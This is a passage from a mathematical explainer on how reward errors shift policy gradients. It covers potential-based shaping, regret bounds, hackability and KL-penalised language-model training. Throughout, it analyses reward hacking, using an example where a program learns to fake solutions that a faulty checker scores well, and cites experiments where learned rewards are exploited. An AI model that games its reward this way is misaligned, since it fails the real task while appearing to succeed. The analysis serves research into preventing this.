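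In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then total 1, so the program can gain reward by going back and forth. If a step back also subtracts 3, the two steps total −2, the same as without any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and adds

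$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each step. The bias $b(s,a)$ is the average of this quantity over the possible next states. In the discounted sum over an episode, the potential of each intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t)=\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0).$$

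Taking the average over episodes gives

$$B(\theta)=\gamma^H\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_H)]-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The second term does not depend on the policy, because the policy does not affect the starting state. With an infinite horizon, $\gamma<1$ and a bounded potential, the first term vanishes and $B$ is constant. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result to work by Porteus in 1975, and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time.

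With a finite horizon, the first term remains, and its gradient is $\gamma^H\nabla\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_H)]$. The policy therefore learns to finish in states with a high potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this can make a program learn the wrong choice. In his example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a starting potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the program learns to prefer the state with no reward. This happens for any $\gamma$ above $10/99$.

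Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that end elsewhere. Dropping the added reward on the last step, as an earlier proposal suggested, does not work because the potential of the second-to-last state remains in the sum. More generally, the final term does not change what is learned whenever the program's actions cannot change the term's expected value.

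If all episodes have the same length, any constant final potential works. If lengths vary and $\gamma<1$, the constant must be zero, because an episode of $T$ steps would otherwise end with a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ that depends on $T$. For example, the constant error $c$ discussed above is equivalent to giving every state, including the last, the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$, so it favours longer episodes when $c>0$ and shorter ones when $c<0$.

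In the two-step problem, let $\Phi(s_2)=1$ and let the potential be zero everywhere else. With $\gamma=0.5$, an attempt earns an extra $0.5$ at the first step. Either action at $s_2$ then loses $1$, which is discounted to $0.5$. The discounted errors in every episode sum to zero, so $\nabla B=0$.

If the developer cuts each episode after the first step, perhaps to save computing time, no later term cancels the 0.5 for attempting. The bias return becomes $\gamma p$, which shifts the $\theta_1$ component by $\gamma p(1-p)=0.125$. Since the cut also removes every true reward, this shift is the whole update. Setting the potential to zero where the episode stops removes the shift.

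A developer can use a final potential to make up for the missing steps. With $\Phi(s_2)=0.5$, the true value of reaching $s_2$ at $q=0.5$, the shift would be 0.0625, which equals the $\theta_1$ component of $\nabla J$ for the full two-step problem.

### Why an error in a state's reward is not a baseline

In a problem with several steps, a reward error that depends only on the state usually changes the expected update, even though a baseline that depends only on the state never does. Suppose the checker adds 0.6 to the reward for both actions at $s_2$. The error does not affect the choice between those actions, so the $\theta_2$ component of the shift is zero. But a program must attempt the problem to reach $s_2$, so $B=0.6\gamma p$ and the $\theta_1$ component is $0.6\gamma p(1-p)=0.075$.

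The algorithm subtracts the baseline $c(s_2)$ only from the return that multiplies the score of the action at $s_2$. But a reward at $s_2$ is also part of the return from $s_1$, so it multiplies the score of the earlier action as well. $Q^b$, which measures future errors, is the same for both actions at $s_2$ but differs between the two actions at $s_1$.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it adds $\gamma\Phi(s_2)$ on the way into $s_2$ and subtracts $\Phi(s_2)$ on the way out. With a final potential of zero, the training return from any step is

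$$\tilde G_t=G_t-\Phi(s_t).$$

The shaped return from step $t$ is the true return minus the baseline $\Phi(s_t)$. REINFORCE with shaped rewards therefore gives the same estimate in every episode as REINFORCE with the true rewards and this baseline. For the same reason, as Klassen notes, shaping lowers the expected return from taking any action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, under any policy.

The choice of potential can still affect the variance of the gradient estimate. With $\Phi(s_2)=0.5$, an accurate checker's rewards of 1 for a proper solution and 0 for a fake become 0.5 and $-0.5$. At $p=q=0.5$, REINFORCE's estimate for $\theta_2$ is then 0.125 after every attempt, instead of 0.25 after a proper solution and 0 after a fake.

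### Offsets that depend only on the prompt

When a language model writes one answer per prompt, a reward error that depends only on the prompt does not change the expected policy gradient. If the reward model adds $k(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$, then $B$ is the average of $k(x)$ over the prompts. The policy does not affect which prompts are drawn, so the gradient of $B$ is zero. Equivalently, $k(x)$ is the same for every answer to $x$, so for each prompt its covariance with the score is zero.

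Reward models trained on comparisons have arbitrary offsets of this kind. Like the constant $c$, $k(x)$ cancels when annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so such comparisons cannot reveal it. A reward model can therefore have a large mean squared error and still train the policy correctly. Shang and colleagues criticise mean squared error and other standard measures of reward quality for counting every deviation from the true reward as harmful.

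Offsets increase the variance of plain REINFORCE, as the 10 points that both actions earned did in the earlier example. Subtracting the average reward of several answers to the same prompt removes them. Offsets also don't affect the result of dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards, because adding a constant to all the rewards leaves their standard deviation unchanged. However, comparing average scores on two different sets of prompts can be misleading, since a difference may come from $k(x)$ alone.

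In a conversation with several turns, the program's earlier answers are part of the later prompts. If training adds up the rewards from all turns, an offset in the reward for a later prompt can change which earlier answers the program learns to give. Suppose a reward model gives 0.6 too much to every answer in conversations about cooking. This offset gives the program no reason to change its answers once the subject is cooking, but the program can gain reward by steering the conversation there.

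Developers of several well-known chatbots have treated each turn as a separate task. Knox and colleagues note that this amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to zero. The offsets are then harmless. Knox and colleagues find the choice unexplained and at odds with the usual practice of adding up rewards over a whole task, though they call the technique remarkably effective. If a developer started counting later turns but kept a reward model trained on single-turn comparisons, the reward model's arbitrary offsets would matter.

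### Which reward changes are harmless in general

If the parameters can express every policy, then every harmless bias has the form of potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero. To see why, include the step number in the state and suppose that all policies earn the same bias return. Take two policies that both reach some state $s$, choose different actions there and are otherwise identical. Their bias returns are equal, so $Q^b(s,a)$ must be the same for both actions. Call this common value $V^b(s)$. Separating the immediate error from the later ones gives

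$$b(s,a)=V^b(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^b(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the shaping formula with $\Phi=-V^b$, and the final potential is zero because no errors remain after the last step. For a prompt offset, the potential of the prompt is $-k(x)$. For a constant error in episodes of fixed length, the potential depends on the number of steps left.

Ng and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the problem, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policies. The faulty checker with $w=0.6$ preserves the best policy in the two-step problem only because a proper solution earns 1. If a proper solution earned 0.5, the program would learn to fake a solution under the same error.

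When the problem is known, many more changes preserve the best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward preserve various things computed from it. The paper assumes finitely many states and an infinite horizon, and allows the reward to depend on the next state.

| What must stay the same | Changes that preserve it |
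|---|---|
| The return of every possible episode | Shaping with $\Phi=0$ in all starting states |
| The probability of preferring one episode to another (Bradley–Terry) | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ in all starting states |
| The preference between any two lotteries over episodes | The same shaping, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| The best policy when training also rewards randomness | Any shaping, and moving reward between possible next states |
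| The set of best policies | Any change that passes the test below |

The first three rows also permit any change to rewards that the program can never reach. The zero-shift condition is less strict about starting states than these rows, because the policy's gradient does not depend on comparisons between episodes with different starts. But it does not permit multiplying all rewards by a positive number, because that changes the gradient's length, though not its direction.

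The test for best policies uses a function $\Psi(s)$, which plays the role of the best achievable return from each state under the new reward. The new reward passes if some $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were best under the old reward. For the faulty checker, we can take $\Psi(s_2)=1$, $\Psi(s_1)=\gamma$ and zero after the end. At $s_2$, the left-hand side is 1 for a proper solution and $w$ for a fake, so the checker passes for any $w<1$. At $w=1$ it fails, because faking then becomes equally good.

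A reward bias that preserves the best policies can still change what is learned if training also rewards randomness, as an entropy bonus does. The best policy then mixes actions in proportions that depend on the differences between their rewards. Suppose the bonus at $s_2$ is 0.5 times the entropy of the choice. The best policy solves $1/(1+e^{-2})=88\%$ of problems properly with an accurate checker, but only $1/(1+e^{-0.8})=69\%$ when fakes earn 0.6. Shaping would not change these proportions.

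Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the ranking of all policies when an algorithm may not find the best one, but they leave open which reward changes preserve it. A change that never shifts the policy gradient does, because it adds the same constant to every policy's return.

Moving reward between next states is harmless only while the probabilities of those states stay the same. Suppose an attempt leads to an easy or a hard problem with equal probability, and the checker adds 0.2 to the attempt's reward if the problem is hard and subtracts 0.2 if it is easy. The average error for an attempt is zero, so $\nabla B=0$. If the developer later trains on a set where 80% of the problems are hard, the average error becomes $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.2=0.12$, and the program learns to attempt too many problems. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward equivalent to the true one in the first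 environment can have any average for actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the second.

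## What the shift does to the true return

Gradient ascent on $J+B$ can raise or lower the true return $J$. Over one small update, the outcome depends on the angle between $\nabla J$ and $\nabla B$. Over a long run, it depends on where $J+B$ has its maximum. These two effects can have opposite signs, so $J$ can rise at first but end below its starting value, or fall at first and later reach its maximum.

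### One small update

With exact gradients and a small step size $\alpha$, an update adds $\alpha(\nabla J+\nabla B)$ to the parameters. The true return then changes by approximately $\alpha$ times

$$\langle\nabla J,\ \nabla J+\nabla B\rangle=\|\nabla J\|^2+\langle\nabla J,\nabla B\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The first term is the progress that an accurate reward would bring. The true return falls when

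$$\langle\nabla J,\nabla B\rangle<-\|\nabla J\|^2,$$

that is, when $\nabla B$ pushes against $\nabla J$ with a component longer than $\nabla J$ itself. This cannot happen as long as $\nabla B$ is shorter than $\nabla J$. A bias gradient at right angles to $\nabla J$ has no first-order effect at all, whatever its length.

The two-step problem starts in exactly this situation. At $\theta=0$ with $w=0.6$, $\nabla J=(0.0625,\,0.0625)$ and $\nabla B=(0.0375,\,-0.0375)$ are at right angles. The true return rises at the rate 0.0078, as fast as with an accurate checker, because the gain from attempting more problems makes up for the slower progress in solving them. For other policies and other values of $w$, the rate is

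$$\gamma^2p^2q\Big[(1-p)^2\big(q+(1-q)w\big)+(1-w)\,q(1-q)^2\Big].$$

If $w$ is between 0 and 1, no term is negative, so the faulty checker never lowers the true return during training. If $w$ is above 1, the last term is negative, and it outweighs the other term once the program attempts nearly every problem.

### A covariance for single answers

The condition is simpler under the natural gradient for a language model that writes one answer to a prompt. The natural gradient is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is the covariance matrix of the score. The update then depends on how the distribution over answers changes, not on how the parameters describe it.

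Suppose each answer $y$ has its own logit. The ordinary gradient raises the logit at the rate $\pi(y)\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde m\big)$, where $\tilde m$ is the policy's average training reward. The natural gradient removes the factor $\pi(y)$, so the answer's probability changes at the rate $\pi(y)\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde m\big)$. The true return therefore changes at the rate

$$\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde m\big)=\mathrm{Cov}(r,\tilde r)=\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,b).$$

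The variance and covariance are taken over the answers the current policy gives. The true return falls exactly when the training reward and the true reward are negatively correlated among those answers.

In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates long answers by 0.2, $r$ has a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of $-0.02$ with $b$, so the bias slows the improvement in the true return by an eighth.

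The plain softmax gradient keeps the factor $\pi(y)$ in the logit's rate, which gives each answer a weight of $\pi(y)^2$ instead of $\pi(y)$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-m\big)\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde m\big),$$

where $m$ is the average true reward. In the same example, the bias now slows the improvement by 16%. The squares give most of the weight to the commonest answers, and this can reverse the sign. Suppose a policy gives one particular fake solution 40% of the time, and a checker scores it 0.6 instead of 0. The policy also has twenty correct answers with a probability of 1.5% each and thirty wrong ones with 1% each, all of which the checker marks accurately. The covariance of $r$ and $\tilde r$ is 0.138, so the natural gradient raises the true return. The plain gradient lowers it, at a rate of about 0.0009, because the single fake has more weight than the twenty correct answers together.

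### The most that a bias can cost

Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters with the highest true return and $\tilde\theta$ those with the highest training return. By definition, $\tilde\theta$ does at least as well as $\theta^*$ on the shifted objective:

$$J(\tilde\theta)+B(\tilde\theta)\ \ge\ J(\theta^*)+B(\theta^*).$$

Moving terms across gives

$$J(\theta^*)-J(\tilde\theta)\ \le\ B(\tilde\theta)-B(\theta^*).$$

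The left-hand side is the regret, the true return lost by optimising the wrong objective. It is no larger than the extra bias return that the policy collects at $\tilde\theta$. If every error is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, no policy's bias return can exceed $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1})$ in either direction, so

$$J(\theta^*)-J(\tilde\theta)\ \le\ 2\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

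With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=100$, the limit is about $127\varepsilon$. As $H$ grows, it approaches $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, twice the reward-error term in the bound by Timor and colleagues. The factor of two arises because their bound compares two values of the return for one policy, while here the error can overstate one policy's return and understate another's.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one answer is better than another by slightly less than $2\varepsilon$, and the checker scores the better one $\varepsilon$ too low and the worse one $\varepsilon$ too high. The worse answer then gets the higher score, and choosing it lowers the true return by almost $2\varepsilon$.

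In most problems the limit is far larger than the actual loss. For the two-step checker with $w=0.6$, the limit is 1.8, but the true return can never exceed 0.5 and the actual loss is zero. The bound in terms of $B$ is exact in this case, because the best policy under either reward never fakes a solution and so collects no bias. First subtracting any harmless bias of the kind described in the previous section can also tighten the limit.

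Training rarely reaches the exact maximum. If it stops at parameters whose training return is within $\delta$ of the maximum, the same argument gives the bound with $\delta$ added to the right-hand side.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The bound depends on the largest error, but developers usually measure the average error on test examples. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can fit its training data well and still lead to a policy with high regret.

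Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a reward model is exact except for one wrong answer, which it scores 1.5 instead of 0. If that answer makes up one in a thousand test examples, the model's average error is only 0.0015. But the policy with the highest training return always gives that answer, so its true return is zero.

The test set does provide some guarantee. If every possible answer makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of the test data and the average size of the error is $\varepsilon$, the sizes of the errors on any two answers add up to at most $\varepsilon/\delta$, and so the regret for a single answer is also at most $\varepsilon/\delta$. In the example this limit is $0.0015/0.001=1.5$, which is too high to rule out the complete loss that occurs. A language model has so many possible answers that $\delta$ is too small for any achievable average error to give a useful limit.

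If the test answers come from the starting policy, average error is more informative about early training, because answers that this policy almost never gives barely affect the first updates.

### A true return that rises and then falls

The two-step problem with $w=1.5$ shows how much the early and final effects on the true return can differ. A fake solution now earns more training reward than a proper one, so the best policy under the training reward attempts every problem and fakes every solution. Its true return is zero, which is 0.5 below the best possible. The bound in terms of $B$ allows a loss of up to 0.75. At $\theta=0$, however, training still increases the true return. The table tracks the policy as it trains from $\theta=0$, with $\gamma=0.5$ and exact gradients in very small steps.

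| Stage | Attempts ($p$) | Proper solutions ($q$) | True return | Training return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Highest true return | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.160 | 0.49 |
| Back to the starting value | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.125 | 0.62 |
| Later | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

At first the program skips half the problems, so attempting more of them can raise the return a lot under either reward. This gain hides the effect of the growing share of fakes. Once the program attempts about three quarters of the problems, the fakes lower the true return by more than further attempts raise it. The training return rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would not notice the true return falling.

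The true return can also fall before it rises. Suppose an otherwise accurate checker subtracts 0.9 from the reward at every step, and a program begins by attempting half the problems and properly solving 20% of those it attempts. The penalty for an attempt exceeds the average reward it earns, so the program learns to skip problems, and the true return falls from 0.05 to about 0.005. Meanwhile, the program learns from its few attempts to solve problems properly. Once it solves more than 90% of those it attempts, attempting becomes worthwhile, and the true return eventually climbs to its maximum of 0.5.

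### The geometry behind it

Karwowski and colleagues use the discounted visit frequencies from the second proof of the identity to explain the rise and fall. The frequencies that policies can produce form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in the same space, and the return measures how far a policy lies in that direction.

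Each policy in the two-step problem can be plotted as a point $(x,\,y)$, where $x=\gamma pq$ is the discounted frequency of proper solutions and $y=\gamma p(1-q)$ is that of fakes. All policies lie in the triangle where $x$ and $y$ are at least zero and $x+y$ is at most 0.5. The true return is $x$ and the training return is $x+1.5y$. From the starting point $(0.125,\,0.125)$, steepest ascent on the training return follows a straight line in the direction $(1,\,1.5)$. The true return rises along this line until the line meets the edge $x+y=0.5$ at $(0.225,\,0.275)$. There the program attempts every problem and can gain training return only by replacing proper solutions with fakes, so the path turns and follows the edge to $(0,\,0.5)$, where the true return is zero. A policy gradient takes a more curved path, so its true return peaked at 0.16 rather than 0.225, but it turns for the same reason.

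Karwowski and colleagues study steepest ascent on the training reward, starting from inside the polytope of occupancy measures. They show that the true return rises along the first segment of the path if the angle between the training reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, measured after removing any parts that no policy can affect. The true return may fall after any later turn. Each turn also takes the path further from the direction of the training reward, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

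The angle depends on the choice of coordinates. It is 56 degrees in the triangle but more than 90 degrees in the larger space that Karwowski and colleagues use, which includes the frequencies of all state–action pairs, even those at $s_1$. Steepest ascent in that larger space would lower the true return from the start. The end point is the same in both spaces, but whether a bias helps or harms at first depends on how the algorithm measures distance, as it did with the natural and plain gradients.

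To see how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, random decision problems and branching trees. In each, they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten training rewards. They then computed policies under growing optimisation pressure, for instance by shrinking a bonus for randomness. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true return peaked and then fell. The pattern can therefore occur without a specially designed problem, but the percentage depends on the random rewards, and a designer's mistakes are not random mixtures. The experiments also used value iteration, which needs a full description of the problem, instead of a policy gradient.

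### When to stop

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping training before the true return starts to fall. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\psi$ of the training reward. If the policy's frequencies are moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the training reward, they are moving at an angle of at most $\varphi+\psi$ to the true one. The true return is therefore rising as long as $\varphi+\psi<90°$, which is equivalent to $\cos\varphi>\sin\psi$. The developer can compute $\cos\varphi$ during training by dividing the gain in training return per unit of distance moved by the length of the training reward vector. Karwowski and colleagues stop as soon as $\cos\varphi$ drops below $\sin\psi$.

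In the triangle, the ratio falls from 1 on the first segment to 0.20 along the edge, which is below $\sin 56°=0.83$. The rule therefore stops the program at the turn, where the true return is highest on the path.

The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss arises because the rule has to stop before any reward within the angle would begin to fall, and the true reward is usually not the first that would. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

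A developer also needs a value for $\psi$. If it is too low, the rule may offer no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from occasional expert judgements of the true reward. However, the visit frequencies take a lot of computation in large problems, and for a language model they would cover every possible answer. The rule is therefore more useful for explaining why stopping early works than for training a language model.

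### Rewards that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if some policy has a higher return than another under one reward and a lower return under the other, and unhackable otherwise. If the training reward and the true reward are an unhackable pair, an increase in the training return can't lower the true return, however far training goes and whichever path it takes.

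They prove that unhackability is almost impossible. If the program may choose any probabilities for its actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy that takes every action with some positive probability lies inside the polytope and can move slightly in any direction. Unless the two rewards point the same way, some direction increases one return and decreases the other. After subtracting a harmless bias, $b$ would therefore have to be a multiple of $r$, as when a checker doubles every mark.

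The result holds even if we consider only policies whose training return is within some fixed distance of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies.

More rewards can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. In an example from the paper, a robot chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher is worse for the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. But even the first reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 10% then scores 0.1 and is worth 0.1 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

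Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. A reward is hackable if some change of policy raises its expected value while lowering the true return, but the algorithm may not make that change. The two-step checker with $w=0.6$ is hackable because it ranks some pairs of programs wrongly, yet exact gradient steps on its reward never lower the true return if they are small enough.

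*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability too restrictive and compares the trained policy with a reference policy instead. Under its definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, the training reward must be correlated with the true reward when the reference policy acts. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. For single answers, the covariance formula implies that, given this correlation, the first natural-gradient step from the reference policy raises the true return. Hacking in this sense then means that the true return rises early but ends below its starting value. The two-step checker with $w=1.5$ produces this pattern, even though training follows the plain gradient.

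### Paying for progress towards a goal

Some reward errors that are small compared with the largest reward can lead to the worst possible policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards given for a useful intermediate step as if it were valuable in itself.

The example has three states. The program spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and attempts to leave rarely succeed. From there it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of $-1$, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward $M$ and sends the program back to the common state. The objective is the average reward per step over an unlimited time.

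If $M=100$ and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, a program that always moves on averages 0.97 per step. Suppose the training reward for the intermediate state is 5 instead of $-1$. A program that stays there forever then earns 5 per step in training, while the one that always moves on earns only 1.03, because it must wait about a hundred steps between visits to the goal. Training therefore favours staying, which has a true average of $-1$, the lowest possible. Although the error of 6 is small compared with the reward of 100 at the goal, it is large compared with the 0.97 per step that the best program earns.

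Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. They mix the true reward with the long-run value of each state, which is the expected future reward from that state. For any positive weight on the value, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst under the true reward if $M$ is large enough and escape from the common state is rare enough.

The mixed reward adds its bonus again at every step the program stays in a valuable state, whereas potential-based shaping subtracts its bonus when the program leaves.

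Rewards learned from human choices can contain this error because people choose with the future in mind. If annotators compare single moves and judge each by what it could lead to, the standard Bradley–Terry fit recovers the value of the states rather than their reward. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a program with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They consider a problem vulnerable when the program cannot visit the most rewarding states often and can remain in a promising state that gives little reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they do not expect a real learned reward to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

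### How an error can help

The regret bound describes the end of training, but real runs stop long before that. Shang and colleagues find that some errors make the true reward rise faster. They sort errors on single answers into three groups.

| Effect | Error |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best one |
| Harmful | A common bad answer gets a middling score |
| Benign | A wrong score is below the policy's initial average |
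| Benign | The wrongly scored answer is very rare at the start |
| Beneficial | A common, mediocre answer gets a low score |

The first harmful error can lead to reward hacking, and the second can delay learning even if the best answer still scores highest. An inaccurate score below the initial average is usually benign because the policy moves away from the answer whatever its exact score. The exception is the best answer, which the policy should not move away from.

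The beneficial error comes from the factor $\pi(y)$ in the plain softmax gradient. One of the paper's simulations has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. The other three have a reward of $-1$ each and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the best answer's logit rises at a rate of $0.05\times1=0.05$ and the mediocre one's at $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The mediocre answer's logit rises so much faster that the best answer at first becomes *less* likely. When the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls.

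If the training reward gives the mediocre answer $-1$ as well, the average reward falls to $-0.9$. The best answer's logit now rises at the rate $0.05\times1.9=0.095$ and the other logits fall, so the policy converges directly to the best answer.

This error shifts the objective and fails the local test. At the start, the true return falls at a rate of 0.0085 because the policy gives up an answer worth 0.8. An accurate reward would raise the true return at a rate of 0.23. But the maximum stays where it was, because the best answer has no error and still scores highest, so $B(\tilde\theta)=B(\theta^*)$ and the regret is zero. The error changes the path from the start to the maximum, and the new path avoids the region where the accurate reward produces almost no gradient.

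The main theorem bounds this delay in terms of $\pi_0$, the starting probability of the best answer. With the accurate reward, the time to come close to the maximum grows at least as fast as $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ as $\pi_0$ shrinks. If the mediocre answer is instead scored as low as the bad ones, the time grows no faster than $\pi_0^{-1}$. The difference between the two times therefore grows without bound, but their guaranteed ratio grows slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when $\pi_0$ is one in a million.

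The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features of the answers. It also assumes that these features are unrelated across answers, so that favouring one answer does not directly change another's logit. Shang and colleagues show that the result depends on this last assumption. If the best and the mediocre answer have opposed features, the delay gets longer. If their features are very similar, a low score for the mediocre answer lowers the best one too and can prevent the policy from ever reaching it.

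A reward error that gets one algorithm out of a long stall may help another much less. Under the natural gradient, for example, the logits rise at rates that do not depend on $\pi(y)$. The ratio of the best answer's probability to the mediocre one's therefore grows exponentially from the start, and the delay increases only with the logarithm of $1/\pi_0$.

### Tests on language models

If errors differ so much in their effects, a reward model's ranking accuracy should be a poor guide to the results of training. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the right answer higher. Shang and colleagues tested this prediction with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each language model with each reward model three times, and used another reward model to stand in for the true reward. They also tried a modified accuracy,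 which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the language model's average.

The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the ordinary one, but the rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 for every measure and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted the gain even less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

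One reward model, a version of InternLM2 with 1.8 billion parameters, shows why no single rating of a reward model could work. It ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13. Training the smallest Llama model with it lowered the true reward by 1.95, while each of the other twelve reward models raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. The true reward also fell with the Qwen model, but with OLMo the same reward model produced the largest gain of all. Its errors were the same each time, but the language models gave different answers, so the covariance of the errors with the score differed too. The runs are not an exact test of the identity, because they normalised the rewards and included a small KL penalty. The reward model used in place of the true reward also has errors of its own.

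In a second experiment, on partial credit, Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. One instruction might be to begin the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 for following both instructions and 0 otherwise. One training reward matched it, and the other gave half a point for each instruction followed. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one under partial credit. Answers that followed only one instruction were common and earned half a point, which is an example of the second harmful error in the table.

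In this setting, the accurate reward taught the model both instructions in roughly half the runs. In the others, the model learned neither because it produced too few fully correct answers to learn from. When the model followed the two instructions about equally often at the start, both the accurate reward and partial credit tended to work well. For some other pairs of instructions, partial credit taught both but the accurate reward failed, often because the model almost never satisfied both at the start.

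## Biased reward models and the KL penalty in language-model training

A KL penalty keeps a language model close to its reference model, so training on a biased reward stops before it reaches the maximum of $J+B$. For a single prompt, the policy instead climbs

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\tilde r(y)-\lambda\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The maximum of this objective has an explicit formula, which gives the effect of a reward error on the probability of every answer.

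### The exponential tilt

Suppose the policy can assign any probabilities to the answers, and let

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\lambda},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{\tilde r(y')/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\tilde r(y)=\lambda\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\lambda\log Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and leave

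$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as an exponential tilt of the reference model.

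Since $\tilde r=r+b$, the odds between two answers are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\lambda}\;e^{(b(y_1)-b(y_2))/\lambda}.$$

The last factor is the effect of the bias. If the reward model overrates $y_1$ by 0.3 relative to $y_2$, the factor is about 20 at $\lambda=0.1$ and about 400 at $\lambda=0.05$, because halving $\lambda$ squares it. An error that is the same for every answer to the prompt cancels, as it does without the KL penalty.

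In the earlier example with three answers, the reward model overrates long answers by 0.2. At $\lambda=0.1$, an accurate reward would give the long correct answer a probability of 37.5%, and the biased reward raises this to 82%. The wrong answer almost disappears in both cases, so the bias barely affects the model's accuracy, though it greatly changes its style.

The formula requires a policy that can set the probability of every answer separately, and a real language model has far too few parameters for that, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The rearranged objective still applies, so the best policy that the parameters can express is the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Its average training reward is never below the reference model's, because the reference model is itself one of the available policies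 and has a KL penalty of zero. Its average true reward, however, can be lower than the reference model's.

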